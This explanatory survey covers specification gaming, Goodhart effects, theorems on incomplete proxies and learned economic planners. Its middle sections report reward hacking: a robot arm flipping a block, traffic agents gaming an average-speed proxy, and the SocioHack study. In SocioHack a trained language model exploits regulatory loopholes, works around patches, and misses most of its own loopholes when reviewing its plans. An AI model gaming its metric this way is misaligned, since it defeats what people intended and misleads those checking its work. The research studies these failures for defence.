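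Keeping information private can make coordination harder, to varying degrees. In *CalBench*, Zou, Yao and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents arrange meetings without seeing each other's calendars. The seven models tested scheduled between 77% and 93% of their meetings. When agents stayed silent, the others sometimes lacked the information they needed to share the inconvenience fairly. But when some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, the model that revealed least, Llama 4 Maverick, also caused the least unnecessary disruption. That measure excludes meetings the agents failed to arrange, and Llama 4 Maverick scheduled only 77% of its meetings.

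A coordinator may also mishandle its access to users' information. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) finds that leading models often fail to keep their priorities stable when users' goals conflict, and that they violate privacy more as conversations go on. This is evidence that merging several agents into one moves some of the difficulty into that agent.

Authority is harder to pool when the users belong to different organisations. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations agree on rules, and open environments with no central authority. One party can impose a coordinator on everybody only in the first kind.

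Whether users would agree to a coordinator depends on how much their interests conflict. In the server example, a coordinator that assigned places by lottery would raise every user's chance from 67% to 89%, so they should all accept it. In the compute-budget environment, the most successful leads were told in their instructions that giving a user nothing was "a normal, defensible outcome". A researcher whose jobs rank last has little reason to accept such a lead, unless the ranking is likely to change from night to night.

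Authority doesn't guarantee a good result either. In Rehm's harshest fishery, letting one agent pass laws without a vote gave a success rate of 15%, not clearly better than voting. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that groups that elected a leader's policy had better welfare and survival than groups with an appointed leader or none. According to Rehm, those leaders steered the discussion while each agent still chose its own catch. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) introduces a riskier arrangement, in which one agent has the right to seize everything left in the shared pool.

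Some of the measures that helped require much less from users than a coordinator does. Random numbers spread Sol's and Gemini's requests across two servers without revealing anything about anyone's job, and the check for unread messages still let every agent decide what to buy.

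## How does an incomplete welfare metric mislead its optimiser?

An agent can search well, have no trouble with other agents, and still leave people worse off because its metric omits something they need. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face, and collected the reward without stacking anything.

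This is specification gaming, and because the objective was a training reward, it is also reward hacking. Both terms describe an agent's behaviour, whereas a Goodhart effect is a change in a statistical relationship. A Goodhart effect can happen without a loophole, for example when a health service picks the clinic with the best figures and those figures were partly luck.

A local optimum is a different problem, because the agent could still score higher by its own metric. One way to tell the two apart is to work out what the intended behaviour would have scored. If stacking would have earned more than flipping, the arm stopped searching too soon. But if the blocks are the same size, stacking and flipping put the bottom face at the same height and earn the same reward, so a better search would give the arm no reason to stack. An agent can have both problems at once if it is gaming its metric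 and a distant way of gaming it would score even higher.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of Goodhart effect, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the metric. Suppose a health service ranks clinics by how much their patients improve, and each score is the clinic's true effect plus luck. If the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a clinic that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. A service that copies the top clinic should expect a smaller gain than the score suggests, but it has still made the best choice it could with those scores.

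Extreme errors in a metric, even if rare, can do more harm than ordinary ones because they can determine which candidates score highest. Suppose one clinic in a thousand enters a patient's identity number in the box for improvement. The top clinics in a long ranking will then be those that made this mistake, and they will be no better than average. If careless clinics also treat patients badly, the top clinics will be worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, prove that when large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, selecting ever higher scores can drive the goal towards its minimum. If errors are normally distributed and vary less than the goal, stricter selection keeps improving the goal, although the scores become less useful for identifying the best of the remaining candidates. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes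 a similar progression, in which strong optimisation becomes useless and then harmful as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of the goal.

Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation pushes the metric into a range where its relationship with welfare no longer holds. Among underfed children, those who eat more are healthier, so calories are a sensible metric for famine relief. But a program that kept raising calories would eventually make the children ill. The designers may have had data from only a small part of the range. If health is 10x − x², where x is calorie intake in some unit, it rises almost in a straight line from 0 to 9 as x goes from 0 to 1. Extending that line to x = 10 predicts 90, but health is actually 0 there.

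Causal Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes the metric without changing whatever linked it to welfare. People who see a doctor regularly may be healthier partly because they have flexible jobs and good transport. If a program books everyone an extra visit, the number of visits goes up, but people's jobs and transport stay the same.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a poverty programme is judged by how many people it helps, its staff can gain by letting the same families fall back into poverty and helping them again. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the example of electricity markets that set prices by a known formula, where the energy company Enron legally raised prices in its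 own favour by timing its maintenance. People who don't intend to cheat can also change what a metric means by responding to it.

Collecting more data on each clinic would reduce the effect of luck on its score, but it would do little about extra visits that don't make anyone healthier, or about staff who have learned how the service counts.

### When an omission is certain to do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when leaving something out of an objective inevitably leads to a bad outcome. In their model, the state of the world is a list of L amounts, one for each thing people care about. More of anything is better, but everything uses resources, and total resource use is limited. Each amount also has a minimum. The agent's proxy rises with some of the amounts and doesn't depend on the rest. The agent changes the world gradually until it has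 raised the proxy as far as possible.

If this process settles on a final state, every unmeasured amount is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the agent could still reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured amount.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about how far welfare can fall. Its condition is that, for every level of welfare u, the set of states that respect the cost limit and have welfare of at least u is compact, ignoring the minimums for now. Roughly, this means that the world can't keep changing in any direction without either breaking the cost limit or falling below u. They prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy and every u, however low, setting the minimum of any one unmeasured amount low enough guarantees that full optimisation of the proxy eventually brings welfare down to u or below.

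Suppose a clinic has 10 staff hours a day. It spends x hours on short first visits, which its metric counts, and y hours on long consultations with chronically ill patients, which the metric omits. True welfare is ln x + ln y, so each extra hour of either kind adds less welfare than the one before. The clinic starts with 2 hours of short visits and 8 of long consultations, and a program then maximises x.

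| Short visits (x, the proxy) | Long consultations (y) | True welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Moving a little time from long consultations to short visits raises welfare at a rate of 1/x and lowers it at a rate of 1/y. At the start, the gain is 0.5 and the loss is 0.125. The two are equal at (5, 5), the best possible split. At (9, 1), the gain is 0.11 and the loss is 1, but the program keeps moving time because its metric includes only the gain. As y approaches zero, welfare falls without limit.

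Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the welfare gained per unit of resources put into an attribute its "sensitivity". They show that, with some further assumptions, their condition holds whenever sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows. Diminishing returns are common, so the condition covers many realistic cases. In their example, a website ranks content, and its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total welfare eventually fell below its starting level whichever two of the four attributes the proxy included.

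Some omissions are harmless, though. If welfare were x + 2y and the metric counted only y, the program would spend all ten hours on y, which would also maximise welfare.

The result also depends heavily on how low the unmeasured amounts can go. If the law guarantees 3 hours of long consultations a day, the program stops at (7, 3), where welfare is 3.04, up from 2.77 at the start. If the law guarantees only 1 hour, welfare falls to 2.20. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem shows only that proxy optimisation would be harmful if the minimums were low enough, and they may not be. Neth adds that the compactness condition can't hold if there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail in such a world too.

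Neth suggests two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best state keeps some unmeasured amount above its minimum. Fully maximising the proxy then misses the best outcome, but may still improve on the present. Actual Balance holds if some unmeasured amount is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that amount at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. With 3 guaranteed hours, the clinic satisfies only Minimal Balance, and with 1 guaranteed hour it satisfies both.

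Actual Balance seems the more useful test in practice, because a health service can apply it to each thing it doesn't measure. For example, it can ask whether patients would be worse off than today if long consultations fell to the legal minimum, however many short visits replaced them. Someone who knows the clinic may be able to answer that without writing down a welfare function. But like the original theorem, the test is about where optimisation ends, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

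### Why early success is poor evidence of safety

Suppose the health service surveys its patients when short visits reach 3, 4 and 5 hours a day, and each time welfare has risen along with the score. The metric works over that range, so a manager could reasonably come to trust it. But long consultations were still fairly plentiful during all three surveys, so the results are little guide to what happens when only one hour of them is left.

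The surveys do contain a hint, because the gains in welfare shrink from 0.27 to 0.13 to 0.04. But a manager could see this only by measuring true welfare, and a service that could do that easily would have less need of a proxy. The gains also don't always shrink so gradually.

An optimiser can also have a good record because its search is weak, as the clinic program did before it discovered the five-minute visit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a more extreme example with two humanoid robots. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there harmlessly. The other is superintelligent and maximises a randomly chosen reward, which could lead it to rearrange the world beyond recognition.

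### Can a simpler metric be safe?

A designer might hope to find a simplified metric that is safe however hard an agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Let P(π) be the average proxy reward of a policy π and T(π) its average true reward. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

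P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′),

and unhackable otherwise.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot does not randomise its choices. A plan that scores higher on this proxy cleans at least one more of the counted rooms and loses at most the kitchen, so the owner is never worse off.

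But this safety disappears if the robot can randomise. A robot that cleans only the attic every day has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while one that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 90% of days has a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but nearly halves the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose from all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or gives every policy the same score. So a useful proxy for an agent that randomises has to rank gambles correctly as well as certain outcomes. Restricting the agent to policies that come close to the highest proxy reward, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help.

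This means that a metric isn't safe merely because it covers a narrow task, such as shortening waiting times. Some simplifications may still be safe. If the agent chooses from a finite list of policies, such as twenty fixed timetables, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict. Under it, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no robot is likely to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too strict, since almost no usable proxy could meet it. So a hackable proxy won't necessarily cause harm. The theorem shows that a designer can't rule out harm just by inspecting a simplified metric, and has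 to consider which policies the agent is likely to find.

### Simulated traffic and a simulated pandemic

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of what happens as an agent with a flawed proxy becomes more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated settings, trained agents on each proxy, and measured the true reward. They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

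In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few cars among simulated human drivers, either where a slip road joins a motorway or at a bottleneck. In the pandemic simulator, the agent tightens, loosens or keeps social-distancing rules each day, choosing from five levels. The simulated population is based on data from Austin, Texas, and the agent sees test results but not the true number of infections. The other settings are insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes and a game in which a plane flies along a river.

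| Setting and true reward | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell? | Abrupt shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle driving | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| | Measures speed only near the junction | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic: health, economy, political cost | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
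| | Omits political cost | Yes | Yes |
| River game: points, smooth movement | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes: low cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

In five of the nine cases, more capable agents earned a lower true reward. In four of these five, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

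The clearest example is the proxy that used average speed instead of commuting time. Smaller networks let their car join the motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger ones kept the car stopped on the slip road. The many cars on the motorway no longer had to brake, so average speed rose, but average commuting time rose too because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

In the pandemic simulator, the larger agent imposed restrictions earlier. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so it did well on health and the economy. The true reward fell because the agent imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of illness, which the researchers counted as politically damaging. Someone who thinks popularity should not affect pandemic policy would call this a success. The diabetes result also depends on a judgement about what matters. Larger networks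 lowered the patient's health risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more, which is better for a patient who can easily afford it and worse for one who barely can.

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated in most cases, including some where the agent gamed the proxy, so a positive correlation gave little protection against this. A case that looks safe by one measure of capability may also fail by another. In the river game, larger networks didn't lower the true reward, but longer training with one of the two proxies did, after the proxy and true rewards had both risen at first.

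These experiments used small networks, and the researchers deliberately made every proxy flawed, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real metrics fail. The abrupt shifts matter more, because they show that steady improvement can end without much warning. Pan and colleagues also tested ways of detecting such shifts, with mixed results.

### Loopholes in real rules

More recent work applies the same idea to language models and public institutions. Liu and colleagues argue that regulations resemble reward functions, because they specify measurable results, thresholds and exceptions but only part of what the lawmakers wanted. To test whether training would lead a model to exploit the gaps, they built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated institutions:

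- 32 reconstruct real rules, in areas such as insider trading and bankruptcy, as they stood before regulators closed known loopholes;
- 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, such as a school system that rewards high graduation rates and so gives schools a reason to push out weak students;
- 20 retell the planted cases in invented worlds, such as a magical academy, to remove clues that a model might recognise.

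The main experiments train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open language model. It reads the rules, its role and how it can earn points, then writes a plan in ordinary language. Nobody tells it to look for loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the institution. It translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their effects from a hidden description of the institution, and adds up the points.

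Each round produces six plans. A plan that makes no sense or breaks a current rule earns no reward. A valid plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the previous record, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among that round's valid plans. Whenever a plan succeeds by exploiting a loophole, the system writes a new rule (a patch) meant to close the loophole and adds it to the instructions. Training then continues under the stricter rules, usually for ten rounds.

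For the 32 real cases, the researchers compared the results with the changes that regulators had made. Recall is the share of those changes that matched a loophole the model found. Precision is the share of the model's loopholes that matched a real change. The alternatives used the same number of plans but did not train the model.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
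| All plans written at once, without patches | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Repeated prompting with the growing list of patches | 42.81% | 79.32% |
| Evolutionary search, combining and altering good plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |

Training helped, but the untrained model found more than half of the historical loopholes just by writing 60 plans, so much of the ability seems to have been there from the start. The model may also have read about these loopholes, which are public knowledge. Prior reading is less likely to be the whole explanation, because trained models also found 52.10% of the loopholes planted in invented worlds. However, writing all the plans at once found 60.60% of the planted loopholes, so the advantage of training on real rules did not carry over to training on planted loopholes.

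In one case, the model played an air traveller who earned a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. It suggested booking a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the connection. It also advised taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to the final destination, and advised against linking the booking to a frequent-flyer account, which the airline could suspend. This plan matched nine of the ten changes on the historical list, so a single broad plan can account for most of the recall in a case.

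### Patches that don't end the search

Liu and colleagues tried several ways to stop the model from finding loopholes. Multiplying every penalty in the scoring rules by up to twenty delayed the first discovery but had little effect on recall. They also tested four common restraints on training, using three sets of rules. Average recall was 0.70 without the restraints and between 0.57 and 0.80 with them. The lowest figure came from making the model's output less varied, which also limits its search for legitimate plans. With only three sets of rules, small differences between these methods mean little.

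When the researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five cases, the model found between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. Many patches banned the wording of a plan or one visible way of earning points but left the underlying weakness in place. In the drug patent and credit card cases, the model adapted its plans to the new wording and kept exploiting the same weakness.

The patches did make the search less productive. The best scores all came by round 50, and in four of the five cases no plan passed the checks in the final round. But the evidence suggests that this kind of patching doesn't reliably end the search.

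Other safeguards also worked poorly. The model often refused when asked directly to hack a system, but almost never refused when asked to earn as many points as possible. When asked to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes that training had found. Four other open models, trained in the same way, found between 46% and 52% of the historical loopholes.

### What a simulated institution can show

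Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether a plan matched a historical change, so the results depend heavily on one model. To check its judgements, two people independently labelled 100 pairs of plans and changes. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini matched the final labels in 93 cases, a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Its seven errors went in both directions, so they are unlikely to have inflated recall by much.

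The simulator translated plans into actions somewhat less reliably. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of its readings overall, and 85.9% when it had recorded at least one action. A misreading during training can reward a plan for something it didn't include.

A trained model might also have learned to exploit the simulator's quirks instead of weaknesses in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed the model pairs of plans and asked which one the simulator would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. This is only weak evidence against the possibility, because reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that earns reward even if the model couldn't have predicted the reward. The close match with historical loopholes is better evidence, since regulators found those loopholes in real institutions.

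A simulator of this kind can show that a model rewarded for points under incomplete rules will, without being asked, produce plans that obey the rules but defeat their purpose. It can also run dozens of rounds of finding and patching loopholes without hurting anyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that lawmakers could use such a simulator to test a rule before passing it, with experts checking whatever the model finds.

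The study by Liu and colleagues can't show how often such plans would work in practice, or how much damage they would do. Real officials use discretion, courts interpret vague rules, and people notice when something looks wrong. The study's fixed list of actions and hidden description of their effects leave out most of this. Liu and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measurement of economic harm.

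SocioHack also does not measure welfare directly. Pan and colleagues could calculate a true reward and observe that it fell, whereas Liu and colleagues mainly use later changes to the rules as evidence that a plan defeated the rules' purpose. This evidence is reasonable for a hospital that raises its discharge figures by sending patients home too early. It is less convincing for the air traveller, because an airline may change its rules to protect its revenue, and a passenger who gets off early to save money may not have made anyone else much worse off.

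## What happens when people adapt to the welfare optimiser?

A planner with a complete metric can still settle on a poor policy if its decisions change how people behave. In the clinic program, patients exaggerated their pain once they learned that reports of severe pain got early slots. People can also adapt honestly, by working more or less, saving, moving house or retraining when a policy changes what these choices are worth to them.

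### The Samaritan's dilemma

*The Samaritan's Dilemma*, a 1975 essay by the economist James Buchanan, describes a simple case. A donor who cares about a poor person decides whether to help, and the poor person decides whether to work. In the version below, each cell gives the donor's well-being and then the recipient's.

| | Recipient works | Recipient doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Donor helps | 4, 3 | 2, 4 |
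| Donor doesn't help | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

The donor does better by helping, whether the recipient works (4 against 3) or not (2 against 0). A recipient who realises this does best not to work, so the donor gets 2 and the recipient gets 4. If the donor helped and the recipient worked, they would get 4 and 3 respectively, which is better by the sum (7 against 6), the minimum (3 against 2) and the product (12 against 8).

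The donor could announce that help depends on work. The recipient would then have to choose between 3 and 0, and would work. But if the recipient ignores the announcement, carrying out the threat would lower the donor's payoff by 2 and the recipient's by 4. A kind donor will probably give in, and a recipient who expects this has no reason to believe the threat. Buchanan suggested that donors could hand the decision to an agent with firm instructions. The danger is that a recipient who is too ill to work would then get nothing.

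### The Lucas critique

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas raised a related objection, now called the Lucas critique, to how governments predicted the effects of new policies. Their predictions relied on statistical relationships in past data, but those relationships came from choices people had made under the old policies. A new policy could change those choices and therefore the relationships.

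For example, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. One explanation is that firms mistook a general rise in prices for stronger demand for their own products, so they hired more workers. If a government deliberately kept inflation high, firms would learn to expect it and the extra jobs would disappear.

Collecting more data under the old policy wouldn't solve this. Lucas wanted economists to model the goals and constraints behind people's choices, which a change of policy is less likely to alter, and use that model to predict how people would respond. These predictions can still be wrong if the model misrepresents people's goals or constraints.

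### Stable and optimal policies

Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let D(θ) be the population as it behaves under policy θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss when θ is applied to a person or situation z. A policy θ* is stable if no other policy has a lower average loss over D(θ*), the population that θ* produces. A policy is optimal if it has the lowest average loss when each policy θ is evaluated on the population it produces, D(θ).

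Suppose a planner gives out θ units of aid, and people's need then becomes

n = 10 + 0.5θ,

because some of them come to rely on the aid. The loss is

(n − θ)²/2 + 4n.

The first term is the harm from giving too little or too much aid. The second is the harm of being in need at all, even when aid covers the need.

A planner that takes current need as given can't affect the second term, so it sets aid equal to need. Need then rises, and the planner raises aid to match again.

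| Round | Aid | Loss if need stayed the same | Need after people respond | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | – | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 15 | 72.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 60 | 17.5 | 73.1 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 70 | 18.75 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 19.375 | 77.7 |
| Limit | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The process converges on θ = 20, where aid equals need and the loss is 80. This policy is stable and better than giving no aid, but the planner's loss was lower in the first round.

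A planner that anticipates the response puts the formula for need into the loss, which becomes

(10 − 0.5θ)²/2 + 40 + 2θ.

The loss has slope 0.25θ − 3, so it reaches its minimum of 72 at θ = 12, where need is 16.

At this optimum, the planner leaves 4 units of need unmet. Raising aid to 16 would increase the loss from 72 to 74, because need would rise from 16 to 18. An official who assumed that need would stay at 16 would expect the loss to fall to 64, and could object to the planner's choice. Like Buchanan's donor, the planner has to withhold aid that looks worthwhile at the time, which may be hard to defend in public.

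Retraining more often doesn't help either, because it only brings the planner to 20 sooner.

How strongly people respond to aid determines whether retraining converges. If need is 10 + kθ, where θ is the amount of aid, each round multiplies the distance from the stable point by k, so retraining converges when k is between −1 and 1. If k is 1.2, each unit of aid creates 1.2 units of need, and both grow without limit. If k is −1.2, aid alternates between too much and too little, and the error grows each round. Moving only halfway to the target each time would make the swings die out, but it would not stop the unlimited growth when k is 1.2.

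Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε measures how far the population moves when the policy changes by one unit, β measures how strongly the slope of the loss depends on the population and the policy, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the policy changes. In the aid example, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. The theorem guarantees only that the policy settles, and the policy it settles on can be clearly worse than another, as in the example.

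### The AI Economist

A planner could instead learn how people respond before it commits to a policy. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) tried this with income tax. Their simulated agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses that earn between 10 and 30 coins depending on the builder's skill. Each run lasts ten tax years. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets at the start of each year and shares the revenue equally among the agents at the end.

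This is a two-level problem. At the lower level, each agent learns to maximise its own utility, which rises with its money and falls with the labour it has done. At the upper level, the planner learns the tax rates that maximise welfare, given that the agents will adapt to them. When the planner changes the taxes, different work becomes worth doing, and as the agents change how they work, the effects of the taxes change too.

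Zheng and colleagues used two welfare objectives. One adds up the agents' utilities, with more weight on those with lower incomes. The other multiplies the total money by an equality index, which is 1 when everyone has the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. If two people have 30 and 10 coins, the index is 0.5 and the product is 20. If a tax leaves them with 18 and 16, the total falls to 34 but the product rises to 32.

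Training can fail before the planner has learned anything useful. Almost every action takes labour, which lowers utility, but few earn income, so an agent that tries actions at random mostly loses utility and may learn to do nothing. This is a local optimum like the one in which the lazy robot got stuck. High taxes early in training can have the same effect, because they take away most of what an agent earns from its first successes. Zheng and colleagues therefore began without taxes and phased in the utility lost to labour. They then introduced taxes with rates capped at 10% and gradually raised the cap. They also made the planner choose its rates almost at random at first, so the agents learned to respond to many tax rates before the planner started to optimise.

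The main comparison was with a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It sets the tax rate on the next coin of income at

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

Here G is the average weight that the welfare function gives to people above that income, and a describes the shape of the income distribution there. The elasticity e is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. With G = 0.2 and a = 2, the rate is about 62% if e is 0.25 but only 29% if e is 1. The formula allows for adaptation, but it leaves out any effect of one person's response on other people's incomes.

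In a one-step economy of 100 agents, where this assumption holds, the planner learned almost the same taxes as the formula gave and achieved about the same welfare. In the full economy with four agents, it beat the formula by 8% on weighted utility and 12% on equality times total money. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. To make the comparison fair, Zheng and colleagues used whichever elasticity worked best for the formula.

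The formula fell short partly because the agents affected each other through trade. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, only the most skilled builder was in that bracket. But this agent then bought less wood and stone, so prices fell and the two least skilled agents earned less from selling. A standard regression on the observed taxes and incomes estimated the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. With G and a as above, using 3 instead of 0.87 would cut the tax rate from 31% to 12%.

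Agents with high incomes also reduced their tax by earning more in some years and less in others, so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets. Like the plans in SocioHack, this broke no rule. It lowers an agent's tax only if the rate falls as income rises over some range. Suppose a tax takes 40% of the first 50 coins earned each year and 10% of the rest. An agent that earns 50 coins in each of two years pays 40 in total, while one that earns nothing and then 100 pays 25. If the two rates are swapped, the steady earner pays 10 and the other still pays 25. This probably explains why the agents didn't shift income under a schedule modelled on US federal tax, where rates rise with income.

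Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to every policy, but this is true only of the responses the simulation allows. The agents can't emigrate, hide income or campaign against a tax, so a planner trained on them can't learn about those reactions. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this field, makes the general point that such results are only as valid as the model behind them.

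An earlier paper also called *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) provided some early evidence by testing a learned tax policy on paid online participants. The policy balanced equality and productivity about as well as the Saez formula and produced higher weighted utility.

### Later planners

Researchers have since made the simulated populations larger and more varied. Most treat taxation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first and followers respond. A leader that correctly anticipates the followers' responses finds the optimal policy, which is 12 in the aid example, but a leader that treats their behaviour as fixed can end up at the stable policy, 20.

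*TaxAI* (2023) trains a government and many households in turn, starting from a market without taxes. Training them in turn doesn't ensure that the government anticipates how households will respond to a new tax, because the households must also have learned to respond to taxes other than the current ones. The AI Economist's agents learned this by training under random tax rates.

*Learning Macroeconomic Policies through Dynamic Stackelberg Mean-Field Games* (2024) simplifies the problem by having each household respond to the population as a whole rather than to each other household. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that this method handled 1,000 households and that its learned policy produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula and nineteen times as much as the 2022 US income tax. No plausible tax reform would multiply a real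 country's output by nineteen, so these figures probably tell us more about the simulated economy than about taxation.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to play both a tax planner and 100 workers. Each worker had a skill level and a biography drawn from US census data. One, for example, was an entrepreneur who saw high taxes as a punishment for success. In the version that included these attitudes, the planner raised welfare 93% above its level under the US tax schedule. The detailed results show that the planner did worse than Saez solutions, although the abstract says it improved on them. A tuned alternative to the planner's schedule raised welfare by 114%. The researchers found it by trying changes around the planner's schedule, so the planner had stopped while nearby policies were still better.

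The experiment also showed that changing policy too quickly reduces welfare. After each tax change, workers took about 120 steps to settle into new habits. When the planner changed taxes every 8 or 16 steps, it reached only 62% to 65% of the best welfare, compared with 85% at 64 steps and 90% at 128. Waiting 256 steps brought no further gain. A planner that revises its policy before people have finished responding judges each policy partly by behaviour that the previous one caused.

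In another version, the workers elected the planner every year. With only three workers, two of them adapted to the policy by repeatedly putting each other in charge of setting it, and the third ended up about 25% worse off.

Rawat points out that most of these methods have no proof that they converge to an equilibrium. In practice, convergence usually means that training has stopped changing the policy. There may also be several equilibria, and Rawat notes that "The AI Economist" and some similar studies did not test whether a different starting point would lead to a different result. A planner could therefore pass every check in its own simulation and still be at one of the worse equilibria.

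### Learned planners and real people

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer et al., 2022) tested a learned planner on people playing for money. In each of ten rounds, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund, which grew by 60%. A planner then divided the fund among them. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10.

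The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained the planner to win the votes of these simulated players. New groups of people played one game under the planner and one under a standard rule, then voted on which to use in another paid round.

| Standard rule | Votes for the learned planner |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% of 776 |
| Payment in proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% of 740 |
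| Payment in proportion to the fraction of one's coins contributed | 54.5% of 1,744 |

The planner mostly followed the third rule but gave almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It had no clear lead over that rule when the three poorer players received only 2 coins each.

Koster and colleagues also trained a planner on simulated players that maximised their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this planner favoured the three poorer players, who were a majority, and neglected the richest. Real people did not respond as the simulated players had. The richest player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group had less to share. When players voted between this planner and the one trained on imitations of people, 57.2% of votes went to the latter.

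Votes are an indirect measure of welfare. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a planner to maximise the total that players took home. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, the planner allocates units to the players, who can keep them or give some back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200. If the planner allocates the whole pool each round and the players give back about 71% of it, the pool refills and they can keep about 57 units a round between them. If they keep everything in the first round, they share 200 units and the game ends.

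The researchers recruited 640 people in 160 groups and assigned 40 groups to each of four rules. The first divided the pool equally, the second gave players units in proportion to what they had just returned, the third mixed these two rules half and half, and the fourth was the learned planner. The table shows the share of games that lasted all 40 rounds.

| Rule | At least one player still active | All four still active |
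|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 60% | 0% |
| Learned planner | 65% | 55% |

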